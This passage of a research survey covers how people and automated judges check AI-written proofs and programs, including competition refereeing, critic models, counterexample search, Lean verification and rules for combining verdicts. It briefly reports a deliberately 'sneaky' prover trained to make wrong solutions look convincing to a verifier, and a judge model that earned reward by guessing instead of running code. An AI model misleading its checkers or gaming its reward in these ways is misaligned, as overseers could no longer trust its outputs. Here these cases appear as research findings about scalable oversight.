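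OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that, based on expert feedback, six of the ten solutions had a high chance of being correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. After reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, OpenAI concluded that one of the six, the attempt at problem 2, was wrong.

OpenAI doesn't identify the entries it chose from several attempts, so problem 2 may not have been among them, but the mistake is still relevant to human checking. People with a strong interest in getting it right had consulted experts and thought the proof was probably correct. They changed their minds only when they had the official commentary and many more readers, neither of which someone choosing an attempt during a competition would have.

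Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician and one of the organisers, raised a different objection when she asked how anyone can judge how much of the result is due to people once they are involved. The rules barred human mathematical input, but OpenAI's interventions varied greatly in how much they could contribute, and a reader can't tell from the final proof which kinds took place. Picking a finished proof adds no mathematics, but suggesting a strategy can supply a central idea, and asking for one step to be clarified can reveal where an expert suspects a gap.

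Even when a person only chooses among the AI system's attempts, that person deserves part of the credit for the result. This may not matter to a mathematician who just wants a proof, but it matters a great deal in a test of what the system can do alone.

### What referees found in the later rounds

The organisers didn't grade the first round, and some of the solutions proved almost impossible to check. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the second round as a formal benchmark. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help in solving the problems, and had people help grade the solutions.

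Thirty mathematicians then met at Harvard for two days in June to referee the answers, without knowing which system had written them. Two or three referees read each answer. They could rate it essentially flawless, publishable with minor revisions, or publishable with major revisions, or they could reject it. If each referee took one problem, he or she had about half a working day for each of the four systems' answers.

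The best system got six or seven of the ten problems basically correct, and ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four or five, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. The organisers counted a proof as basically correct if it needed only minor revisions. The totals are ranges because some proofs were still borderline after specialists had read them closely.

Another research group's use of the results suggests that such disagreements were common. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test set built from the round's 39 solutions. The researchers discarded one system's error-filled proofs, then kept only the remaining proofs on which the referees agreed. Removing one system should have left 29 or 30 proofs, but the final set has 16, so the referees disagreed on nearly half. Some of these disputes may have been about how much revision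 the proofs needed, not whether they were correct.

Of the 16 proofs, 13 were flawed and 3 were correct, even though the two most successful systems together had at least ten basically correct solutions. Referees apparently agreed more readily that a proof was wrong than that it was right, as one would expect when a single error is enough for rejection.

Mohammed Abouzaid, another organiser, told Moskowitz that one of the main findings was how hard the solutions were to check. Referees noticed that the AI systems often gave many citations for routine steps and less detail for the most difficult ones. This makes checking harder for a rater with limited time, since the steps that most need checking are explained in the least detail. Williams called grading AI solutions a "painful, thankless task".

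In a third round in October 2026, thirty experts again graded anonymous solutions. First Proof (2026) reports that the organisers introduced negative scores to discourage systems from submitting wrong answers. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this scoring takes into account the burden of reading an incorrect proof.

The scale ran from −1 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct. If a correct proof earned 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting a proof would raise a system's score on average only when the proof was more likely right than wrong. Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined to answer five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). A person asked only to pick the best attempt in a batch can't decline to choose one.

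The strongest systems did well without human help. ProofCouncil, which combines several models, solved nine problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Both solved two more than their predecessors had in June, but the rounds aren't directly comparable because the problems and the scoring had changed.

### Experts as the standard for model judges

Despite these problems, researchers measure model judges against human experts. One could defend human selection by arguing that people must be the better judges if their verdicts are the standard.

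In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a second person re-marked 50 student solutions without seeing the first marks. Human graders differed from each other much less than the model judges differed from them, and no model gave exactly the same mark as the experts more than 38% of the time. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes model judges that noticed a fatal error in a university-level proof and still gave generous partial credit. In the teaching-assistant study, by contrast, the model often identified real mistakes but penalised them too severely, and it sometimes marked down solutions for taking a different approach from the instructor's.

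When human verdicts are the standard, human mistakes go undetected, and even a perfect judge would be marked wrong whenever the human grader was wrong. On the Open Proof Corpus, the majority of five Gemini 2.5 Pro verdicts matched the human label 88.1% of the time. If 5% of the labels are wrong and Gemini's errors are independent of the graders', its true accuracy would be about 92%, compared with 95% for a single grader. Both figures would be lower if Gemini and the graders tended to miss the same errors.

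The disagreements are hard to resolve because there is no higher authority to ask. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) used a stronger model, GPT-5.5, to re-grade 25 proofs that other model judges had passed and a person had failed. Without seeing either verdict, GPT-5.5 agreed with the person on 15 and with the models on 10. The person was not necessarily wrong on those 10, because some disputes depended on judgement, such as whether an IMO contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

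The larger weakness in the reply is that the graders who set the expert standard are usually very different from a person selecting an attempt during inference. The graders have training, reference solutions, written rules and sometimes a second reader, and the selector may have none of these. The graders' reliability is therefore little evidence that the selector is reliable.

### Problems that the rater can't solve

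Raters don't need to be able to solve a problem to check its solution, because following an argument is usually easier than inventing it. The First Proof referees, for example, could identify errors in proofs they hadn't written. But raters still need enough knowledge to follow each step. If they understand only part of a proof, they can find errors only in that part, and the hardest steps may be elsewhere. If they understand very little, they have to rely on the presentation or on their trust in the model.

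This is already a practical problem in research mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of papers on open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 problems, of which OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63%. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen others, although repairs are normal for new mathematics.

About 42% of the results come with a complete proof in Lean, so nobody needs to check each step by hand. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Nobody had yet confirmed this when Leech and colleagues wrote.

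That leaves about 216 results without a complete formal proof. If two or three referees each spent half a day on every result, as in the second round of First Proof, the checking would take between 216 and 324 working days of referee time. This estimate covers only one attempt per problem. If OpenAI had asked experts to choose among five attempts, the experts could have had up to five times as much to read.

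## Tools that help a person check a solution

Tools can do part of the checking. Some find an input that makes a program fail, some list suspected errors, and some rewrite the solution to make it easier to follow. Proof assistants check formal proofs. With each of these tools, the person still has to take something on trust. The best of them are for programs, because anyone can test a claimed fault by running the code.

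### Counterexamples for programs

Contest programmers already settle arguments about code this way. In some rounds on Codeforces, as *CodeHacker* (2026) explains, contestants can "hack" a rival's program by supplying a test case that breaks it. ARBITER, the model that Deng and colleagues trained to judge programs, automates the search for such a case:

1. ARBITER receives the problem statement, the program and a sandbox in which it can run code. It has no access to the official tests or a reference solution.
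2. It returns a verdict and a written diagnosis. If it suspects a fault other than a failure to compile, it also returns a short script that prints one input.
3. A separate judging system runs the script and checks that the input is legal. A list of 300,000 numbers proves nothing if the problem allows only 200,000.
4. The system runs the program and a reference solution on the input. The counterexample succeeds if the program crashes, exceeds its time or memory limit, or gives a wrong output.

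A person can reject the program without believing ARBITER's diagnosis, but they must trust the legality check and the reference solution. Someone choosing programs during a contest would have neither. They could check the input against the limits in the problem statement and run the program themselves. A crash or a timeout would then be enough to reject the program, but to recognise a wrong answer they would need to know the right one.

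A person can check a counterexample most easily when the input is small. One program with full official marks had to construct a list of numbers that met certain conditions. It used zero to mean "no minimum set", although zero was also a legal minimum. ARBITER's counterexample required a single number with a minimum of 0. The program reported that this was impossible, but a person can easily see that the list [0] works. Between 66% and 89% of ARBITER's legal inputs were under one kilobyte, depending on the test set.

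Deng and colleagues built USACO-JUDGE, a test set of 900 programs for 39 problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad. Five human competitors and five language models wrote the programs, a third of which are correct.

| | Easier divisions (270 programs) | Harder divisions (630 programs) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were right | 94.2% | 84.5% |
| Wrong programs broken by a legal input | 96.6% | 79.4% |
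| Correct programs accepted | 85.0% | 67.3% |
| Accepted programs that were correct | 97.3% | 83.4% |

ARBITER's overall success rate of 63% at finding counterexamples is lower than either figure in the table because it also covers 1,525 faulty programs from another site. Many of those had passed the standard tests before someone found an input on which they failed. GPT-5.5, a much larger general model, reached 82% overall without running any code, but it cost an estimated 29 cents per program, compared with less than half a cent for ARBITER.

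A counterexample can prove that a program is wrong, but the program may still be wrong if none is found. The figures for the harder divisions imply that ARBITER accepts about 7% of wrong programs, and in those cases the person has no evidence to check.

The training also had to reward evidence. When Deng and colleagues rewarded only correct verdicts, the model nearly stopped running code and its accuracy stayed below 60%. Most of the training programs were wrong, so the model could earn rewards by guessing that a program was wrong. They then withheld three-quarters of the reward for rejecting a wrong program unless the model gave inputs that broke it.

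Three competitive programmers checked 400 of ARBITER's written diagnoses and found 83% correct. Of the 65 incorrect ones, 37 were reports of a bug in a program that had full official marks, and none of those 37 had a working counterexample. Among programs that compiled, the counterexample worked for 72% of the correct diagnoses that included one and for 10% of the incorrect or empty ones. A working counterexample proves that the program is wrong and, given these rates, is also good evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

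The explanation is more useful for repairs. Models given ARBITER's verdict and diagnosis usually revised their programs better than those given the verdict and the script. In a trial on the 2026 IOI problems with no human participants, revision guided by ARBITER raised the expected score of gpt-oss-120b from 240 to 385, above the gold cutoff of 361. Revision guided by the official judge's feedback gave an expected score of 335 under the same submission limit, though the two methods used different amounts of computation.

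Other projects have improved individual steps. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) found that inputs designed to expose differences between programs were much better than random inputs for choosing among them. *VeriContest* (2026) uses input generators formally proven to produce only legal inputs, so no separate legality check is needed as long as the formal description of a legal input matches the problem statement.

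### Written critiques

A prose proof can't be run like a program, so the usual aid is a written critique that quotes passages and explains what is wrong with each. The critique replaces the person's own search for errors, but the person still has to decide whether each objection is right and whether the list is complete.

For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to criticise code that ChatGPT had written, and tested it on short Python programs. Contractors planted subtle bugs in the code and recorded them, so the researchers knew what a good critique should find. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, spent about fifty minutes reviewing each program. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did.

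Critiques that made more claims found more bugs, but they also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance without retraining the model. They generated 28 critiques of a program and kept the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + k × number of passages criticised.

A larger k favours longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs but raise more false alarms. The researchers didn't know which balance would help raters most. A missed bug can lead someone choosing among attempts to accept a wrong one. A false alarm wastes their time, and if they believe it, they may discard a correct attempt.

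Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. They made fewer false claims than CriticGPT but more than the unaided contractors, so they missed some of CriticGPT's mistakes.

CriticGPT also reviewed answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without critiques, a second contractor marked down only 6% of the answers rated flawless. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of reading a critique, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

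Mathematicians now use similar tools on their own proofs. Google offered critiques from a Gemini-based system to authors submitting papers to STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reports that more than 100 participants answered a survey, and that 97% of those who agreed to have their answers published found the critiques helpful. One author credited the system with finding an error that made the proof entirely wrong, an "embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months."

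Authors who liked the tool may have been more likely to respond. They were also experts on the papers, and Cohen-Addad and Woodruff note that this helped them filter out invented objections. A person reading an unfamiliar proof would find that harder.

Published error counts suggest that most errors reported by AI critics are real. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed 29 errors that an AI judge had reported in AI-written proofs and confirmed 26. The other three were false alarms, which arose because the judge compared the proofs with a longer human proof that covered a case the problem didn't require. Giving a critic a reference solution can therefore lead to false alarms, though it can also help.

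For *PaperDoctor* (2026), graduate students assessed 1,299 objections to their own draft papers in various sciences. They rejected 25% of the objections the system had labelled errors and 18% of those it had labelled warnings. Objections with the stronger label were not necessarily better, although authors may also be more reluctant to admit an error than a minor weakness.

Missed errors are harder to count. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* compares a critic's objections with 24 errors that human referees reported in its 16 First Proof solutions. This measures both missed errors and false alarms, but a correct objection counts as a false alarm if every referee overlooked the error.

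*MathCoPilot* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 both rejected deliberately flawed proofs of two theorems about differential equations. This test doesn't show whether the models can tell flawed proofs from correct ones, because a critic that rejected every proof would have done equally well.

### Solutions written to be checked

Another approach is to change the solution itself so that a reader can spot mistakes more easily. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI on grade-school mathematics problems. They trained two language models against each other, a large prover that writes solutions and a small verifier that scores them:

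1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the "sneaky" role it earns one for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. The new solutions go into the verifier's training data, and the process repeats.

The training aims to produce a verifier that accepts the helpful solutions and rejects the sneaky ones. To see whether it also helped people, Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. As training went on, the contractors became faster and more accurate on the helpful solutions. They became less accurate on the sneaky ones, though that result comes from a pilot study the researchers call potentially flawed.

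The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a prover trained only to reach the right answer, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. But the other prover's solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors judged them less accurately. By the end of the game, the helpful prover's solutions were about as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct.

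*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the legibility tax, which is the accuracy a solver loses when it is trained to write solutions that are easier to check. The method leaves the solver unchanged and trains a second model, a translator, to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easier to check. The solver keeps its accuracy, but the paper leaves studies with human readers to future work.

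A translator could introduce an error or leave out the step that contained one. When selecting a solution, the person can deal with this by submitting the rewritten version they checked instead of the original. It is less clear that the method would work on olympiad proofs, because checking a grade-school problem in 45 seconds is very different from grading an olympiad-level solution, which took annotators 90 minutes on average.

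### What a Lean proof certifies

Lean certifies that a formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in use. A person still has to compare that statement with the original problem, because small differences matter. For example, Lean's natural numbers don't include negative numbers, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and Lean will accept a proof that a − b is never negative, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. A formal statement can also include contradictory assumptions, from which anything follows. The person should also check for added axioms and for the placeholder "sorry", which tells Lean to skip a proof. In the MathCoPilot study, some Lean proofs depended on parts of the theory of differential equations that the model had declared without proving.

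A formal proof of the right statement may not show that the attempt a person wants to submit is correct. Someone translating a prose proof into Lean may fill a gap in the argument. The theorem is then certainly true, but a grader could still take points off the prose version for that gap.

Writing the formal proof is the main obstacle, but a person can help without knowing Lean. *From Sorry to QED* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called MathEye. A language model drafts a Lean proof, and MathEye replaces each part that fails with the placeholder "sorry" so that Lean can check the rest. It then finds how the gaps depend on one another, picks a small set that would settle all of them, and turns each gap in that set into a yes-or-no question in ordinary mathematical language.

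In one example, the draft didn't prove that an odd function f is zero at zero or justify a use of the fundamental theorem of calculus. MathEye covered both gaps with one question, whether f(x) equals the integral of its derivative from 0 to x.

The researchers tested MathEye on 30 theorems from graduate examinations, with undergraduate and graduate students answering the questions. It completed 28, while five automatic systems together completed nine when they could revise their proofs using Lean's error messages. The median theorem took five questions and about three minutes of a student's time. Choosing the questions by their dependencies cut the total number of questions from 416 to 187.

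The paper calls the results fully verified, but its definitions allow a person's "yes" to be used as an assumption without a Lean proof. In those cases, Lean checks only that the theorem follows from what the student confirmed. The evaluation measured theorems completed, questions asked and time taken, but not how often the students were wrong.

When several attempts have complete formal proofs of the right statement, correctness gives no reason to prefer one. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) points out that a formally correct proof may convey no insight, and that a proof assistant does not flag needless complexity. A person could still choose the clearest proof, which would matter to a reader but would not raise an IMO score if every candidate already deserved 7 points. Preferences matter more at an earlier stage, when a person has to decide which unfinished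 attempt is worth formalising.

### Shared blind spots and overconfidence

An aid can also make a rater's own checking worse. Suppose a rater working alone accepts 30% of wrong attempts, a critic finds nothing wrong with 10% of them, and the rater believes every genuine objection. If the two miss errors independently and the rater still reads everything carefully, only 3% of wrong attempts get past both. That share rises to 10% if the rater stops checking whenever the critic has no objection, or if the rater reads carefully but misses every error the critic misses.

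Even then, the rater does better with the critic than alone. The rater does worse with the critic when they rely on it and it misses more wrong attempts than they would have. If the critic missed 40% of wrong attempts, a rater who accepted every attempt it didn't flag would accept 40% of the wrong ones, compared with 30% when working alone.

A model checking a proof is more likely to miss an error if a related model wrote the proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a manuscript that GPT-6 Pro drafted and then repaired after a checking system called OSVerify found a major error. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, also from OpenAI, found nothing wrong with the repaired version. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. This single case can't show whether the reviews failed because the models were related or because OSVerify checks proofs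 more thoroughly.

Deng and colleagues, however, trained ARBITER from a Qwen model and found that it accepted a smaller share of wrong programs from that same model (2.7%) than from gpt-oss-120b (9.7%). But gpt-oss-120b wrote correct programs more often, so its mistakes may have been harder to find. ARBITER's training and its ability to run code may also have removed some weaknesses it would otherwise have shared with Qwen.

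A critic that has seen a proof's history can also judge it differently from one that starts fresh. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), the critic with the history accepted seven intermediate versions of a solution to one research problem, and the fresh critic rejected all seven. Human referees later judged the solution incomplete. On another problem, a critic accepted a proof that relied on a claim its cited references didn't support, and the referees rejected the proof.

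No published study seems to have measured how often people accept a wrong olympiad solution because an aid found no fault with it. One hint comes from the CriticGPT experiment, in which contractors often kept or deleted the model's comments but less often added their own. Their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's. They may have stopped looking once they had a list to work through, or they may have had little to add. A study could separate these explanations by having raters record their own verdict before they see the critique.

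Some mathematicians are already cautious when an AI review finds no errors. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026), which presents a proof developed with AI, treats agreement among AI systems as a reason to check further. The paper had passed two outside AI-assisted audits but was still released as a preliminary report because nobody had yet independently worked through every long argument by hand.

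## Combining human judgements with automatic scores

If a rater reads a model's critique before deciding, their verdict mixes two judgements that nobody can separate afterwards. If the person and the automatic judge work separately, a fixed rule can combine their verdicts. Most published versions of the four rules below combine models with other models, so their results show how the rules work but not how much a person adds.

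### Screening before a person reads

The simplest rule uses a cheap check to save reading time:

1. Run the automatic judge on all N attempts.
2. Discard the attempts that fail.
3. Have the person compare the survivors and pick one.

In an invented example, 30% of attempts are correct, and the automatic judge passes 90% of the correct attempts and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of fifteen attempts, about seven pass on average, and about four of those are correct. The person then reads about half as many attempts, and the share that are correct rises from 30% to 56%.

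Screening depends on the automatic judge rarely rejecting a correct attempt, because the person never sees what it discards. If only one of the fifteen is correct, there is a 10% chance that the screen removes it. A program that doesn't compile is safe to discard, but a proof that a model rejects may still be sound, so it makes sense for the person to read a few rejected proofs at random to see how many are.

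### Adding the evidence as log-odds

If the error rates of both judges are known, their verdicts can be added up:

1. Start with ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of attempts that are correct. This is the log-odds that an attempt is correct before anyone has judged it.
2. For each judge, add ln(P(verdict | correct) / P(verdict | wrong)), which compares how often that judge gives this verdict to correct and to wrong attempts.
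3. Submit the attempt with the highest total.

Suppose that the person in the example accepts 85% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones. For an attempt that both judges accept, the total is

ln(0.3/0.7) + ln(0.9/0.3) + ln(0.85/0.2) ≈ −0.85 + 1.10 + 1.45 = 1.70,

which corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1.70)), or about 85%.

Simple addition is valid only if the judges err independently. Suppose the person still accepts 20% of wrong attempts overall, but accepts half of those that passed the automatic judge and only 7% of those that failed. After a pass, the person's acceptance then adds ln(0.85/0.5), or 0.53, instead of 1.45, and the probability that the attempt is correct falls to 69%.

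| Automatic judge | Person | Chance of being correct, independent errors | Chance of being correct, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Accepts | 85% | 69% |
| Passes | Rejects | 19% | 28% |
| Fails | Accepts | 21% | 42% |
| Fails | Rejects | 1% | 1% |

An attempt that has passed only the automatic judge is correct 56% of the time. The person's acceptance therefore adds 28 percentage points if the errors are independent and 12 if they are shared, although the person is equally accurate in both cases. If the automatic judge also passed every wrong attempt that the person accepted, attempts approved by both would be correct 62% of the time. That is lower than the 65% for the person's acceptance alone, because the automatic judge would remove some correct attempts but none of the wrong ones the person accepted.

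People should be able to abstain when they can't follow an attempt. Dekoninck and colleagues let graders do this when they lacked the expertise or found a proof too convoluted. An abstention adds nothing to the log-odds sum if it is equally likely for correct and wrong attempts, whereas a guess would add false evidence.

### Estimating the error rates

The hard part is finding the rates. Saad-Falcon and colleagues built a system called Weaver that estimates them for up to 33 reward models and model judges with very few labelled examples. Weaver turns each judge's scores into yes-or-no votes and drops the least informative judges. It then uses the fact that, if two judges err independently,

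P(both accept) = p a₁a₂ + (1 − p) f₁f₂,

where a₁ and a₂ are the rates at which the judges accept correct attempts, and f₁ and f₂ are their rates for wrong ones. The left side can be counted without knowing which attempts are correct. Weaver estimates p from labels for about 1% of the questions, often only five to ten, and searches for the rates that best fit the agreement between all the judges.

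Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 responses to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. On average, the first response was right 68.4% of the time, majority voting 72.2% and Weaver 87.7%. Picking a correct response whenever there was one would have given 91.9%. Averaging the scores of ten highly rated reward models without weighting them gave only 69.1%, so the weighting was important. On MATH500, a set of school-competition problems, this unweighted average did worse than taking the first response, while Weaver reached 93.4%.

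No person judged the responses at inference. Weaver did poorly on AIMO 2024, a harder set of olympiad-style problems, because so few of the responses were correct. Its estimates can also be wrong when judges share errors. In the invented example, the two judges agree in accepting 27% of attempts if their errors are independent and 33% if they aren't. A method that assumes independence would treat the extra agreement as a sign of accuracy and give both judges too much weight. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the shrinking benefit of additional judges to shared biases on hard examples.

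### How much judges' errors overlap

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this overlap among model judges that chose the better of two responses. They convert n judges, whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten judges based on small open models had errors with a correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges (n_eff). GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4. Adding more such judges can't raise n_eff above 1/0.56, or about 1.8. The formula measures how much the judges' average error rate varies, so it doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right.

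Errors were about as strongly correlated between frontier models from different providers (0.42) as between Gemini models (0.40), so using models from different companies didn't make their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more errors, although in that study models from the same developer overlapped more than models from different developers.

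The best argument for including a person is that they may catch errors that models share. If frontier models miss the same gap in a proof, a tenth model's approval is little evidence that the proof is correct, but a person who makes different mistakes could add a lot. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) demonstrates the benefit in image classification. Combining the judgements of a person and a model on the same images was more accurate than using either alone, and it could improve on the model even when the person was less accurate. But people and image classifiers tend to make different kinds of errors. None of these studies measured whether people and language models also do so when reading olympiad proofs, and a subtle gap may be hard for both.

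Judges need to be accurate as well as independent. When Hossain and colleagues added five weak judges to six frontier models, the group's effective number of independent judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, and its majority vote improved from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three frontier models from different companies did better on their own, at 93.3%. Giving an inexpert person an equal vote could also make the result worse.

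The overlap between a particular person and an automatic judge can be measured by having the person assess, say, 40 attempts that the judge passed but that are known to be wrong, without showing them the judge's verdict. The share they accept is the rate to use in the log-odds sum. With 40 attempts, the standard error is at most 8 percentage points, small enough to distinguish the 50% in the example from 20%.

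More automatic verdicts can't replace this calibration. *The RAT* (2026) tested a model judge on questions answered from retrieved documents and found that the judge accepted wrong answers so often that large numbers of its verdicts couldn't replace even a modest amount of human labelling.

### One ranking from both kinds of comparison

When the judges compare attempts in pairs, the Bradley–Terry formula can take in human and model choices together, with a weight w for each judge:

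1. Collect pairwise choices from the person and the model, and record who made each one.
2. Fit a rating r for every attempt so that P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w_k(r_i − r_j))).
3. Submit the attempt with the highest rating.

A judge with a weight of zero chooses at random, and one with a large weight reliably picks the higher-rated attempt. Suppose a person prefers A to B once and a model prefers B to A three times. With equal weights, B ranks higher. If the person's weight is 2 and the model's is 0.5, A ranks slightly higher, by about 0.2 on the rating scale.

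*Who can we trust?* (2026) compares several formulas that include a separate reliability for each judge, one of them an older formula for crowds of human workers. The judges were language models comparing summaries and chatbot responses. The paper used human judgements to check the final rankings and, in one method, to calibrate each judge's probabilities beforehand.

The fit treats every comparison as separate evidence, so a model that easily repeats the same mistake twenty times can outweigh the person even if its weight is small. Learning the weights from the same comparisons makes this worse, because the fit gives high weights to judges that agree with the emerging ranking. If three models favour neatly formatted proofs and the person doesn't, the fit will give the person a low weight. Setting the weights beforehand, using problems with known solutions, avoids this.

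The choice of pairs also affects how many comparisons the person must make. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) simulated the ranking of 100 items with about 550 comparisons. Only full Swiss tournaments, which pair items with similar records, consistently beat a Bradley–Terry fit to random pairs. Five attempts make only ten pairs, so a model can compare them all and leave the closest ones to the person.

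### Asking a person only about doubtful cases

A system can also let the automatic judge decide most cases alone:

1. Have the automatic judge give each attempt a score from 0 to 1.
2. Accept attempts above an upper threshold and reject those below a lower one.
3. Send the rest to the person, whose verdict is final.
4. Send the person a small random sample of the confident cases too, and move the thresholds if the judge's mistakes are too frequent.

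Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, prove that using two thresholds is optimal when the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of attempts scored 0.7 are correct. Calibration alone doesn't save time, because the savings come from scores near 0 or 1. A judge that scores every attempt 0.3 is perfectly calibrated if 30% are correct, but its scores don't distinguish the correct attempts from the incorrect ones.

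The random checks are necessary because errors in the system's confident decisions would otherwise go undetected. Suppose the target is to accept at most 15% of wrong attempts without asking the person. Whenever a check finds a wrong attempt above the upper threshold, the method of Kiyani and colleagues raises the threshold by 0.85 of a step, while a wrong attempt below the threshold lowers it by 0.15 of a step. These adjustments balance when 15% of wrong attempts score above the threshold. Cases found by random checks count for more because each represents many that nobody checked.

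On the hardest problems in MATH, the collection from which MATH500 comes, this method reached 60% accuracy with two resource-intensive checks per problem. Checking every attempt reached 63.5% with 2.8 checks per problem. On Sudoku puzzles, the method nearly halved the number of checks and lost about one percentage point of accuracy. It saved less on hard mathematics because the scores were less decisive, and they would probably be even less decisive on olympiad problems.

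Kiyani and colleagues give human inspection of answers as the main reason for their method, but they define the inspector's verdict as correct. With a real person, the thresholds would limit how often the method disagrees with that person, even when the person is wrong. The method also needs a long series of cases. Even with 1,000 wrong attempts and random checks on 10% of the confident decisions, its guarantee at 90% confidence allows the error rate to exceed the target by about 30 percentage points. In the experiments the rates settled close to the target, but an olympiad with six problems and fifteen attempts at each has only 90 attempts, so the thresholds would have to come from earlier contests.

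In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) prompt a model judge with examples from several annotators and measure how often the simulated annotators agree. If agreement falls below a threshold, set in advance using 500 comparisons that people had labelled, a stronger model takes over. If no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict. When the target was 90% agreement with people on which of two summaries was better, the system decided 56% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 runs. None of the tasks came from competitions. People supplied labels but didn't judge the new cases, though they could judge the 44% left undecided. The guarantee covers agreement with human preferences, which is a weaker standard for a mathematical proof than correctness.

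Other projects also pass doubtful cases from one automatic judge to another. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) do this while training a model, with no people involved. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) describes how to choose which judges to call under a fixed budget.

A simple sign of doubt is an automatic judge's verdict that changes when the two attempts swap places. The system in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) compares every pair in both orders and chooses at random if the verdicts conflict. The pairs with conflicting verdicts would be natural ones to show a person. Similarly, in *QEDBENCH*, two human experts graded each solution where possible, and a third settled their disagreements.

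A person who reviews only the cases where automatic judges disagree will never see those where the judges agree on a wrong answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different type of automatic judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one such judge's confident errors. Passing cases between the two kinds of judge brought only small gains. If frontier models share errors on proofs to the same extent, reviewing only their disagreements will miss many of the cases where a person is most needed.

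### Spending limited expert time

Generating another attempt may cost pennies, while checking one may take an expert an hour. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, study this trade-off with a simple cost model. If generating and scoring an attempt costs c_g and checking one costs c_v, then

total cost = c_g × attempts generated + c_v × attempts checked.

The search ends only when an attempt passes the expensive check. If the system knew how likely an attempt with each score was to be correct, the best policy would be to check only attempts whose chance exceeded a cutoff τ, given by

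c_v × E[max(h − τ, 0)] = τ × c_g,

where h is an attempt's chance of being correct given its score, and E is the average over all attempts. The expected cost would be c_v / τ.

Suppose generating an attempt takes 1 unit of effort and checking it takes 10. One attempt in ten gets a high score and has a 50% chance of being correct, while the others have a 5% chance. The cutoff for checking is then a 25% chance of being correct, so the system should check only the high-scoring attempts. It will use 40 units on average to find a correct one, compared with about 116 if it checked everything.

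A real system doesn't know these chances for a new problem. Dughmi and colleagues' algorithm, ADAP, relies only on higher scores never meaning a lower chance of being correct:

1. Start with a small budget. Generate some attempts and rank them by score.
2. Check the highest-ranked attempts in order and stop if one passes.
3. If none passes, keep the unchecked attempts, increase the budget and generate more.
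4. Rank the whole pool again and repeat.

The total cost is therefore low on easy problems and higher on hard ones. Dughmi and colleagues prove that the expected cost is at most 154 times that of the best policy with full knowledge. In practice, the two costs were much closer.

The experiments tested ADAP on problems from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and on contest programming problems from LiveCodeBench, using small open models and a cost ratio of 10. The expensive check was a comparison with the answer key for HMMT and a run on hidden tests for LiveCodeBench, so neither involved human judgement. The experiments excluded problems for which no sampled attempt was correct.

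| | HMMT (27 problems) | LiveCodeBench (83 problems) |
|---|---|---|
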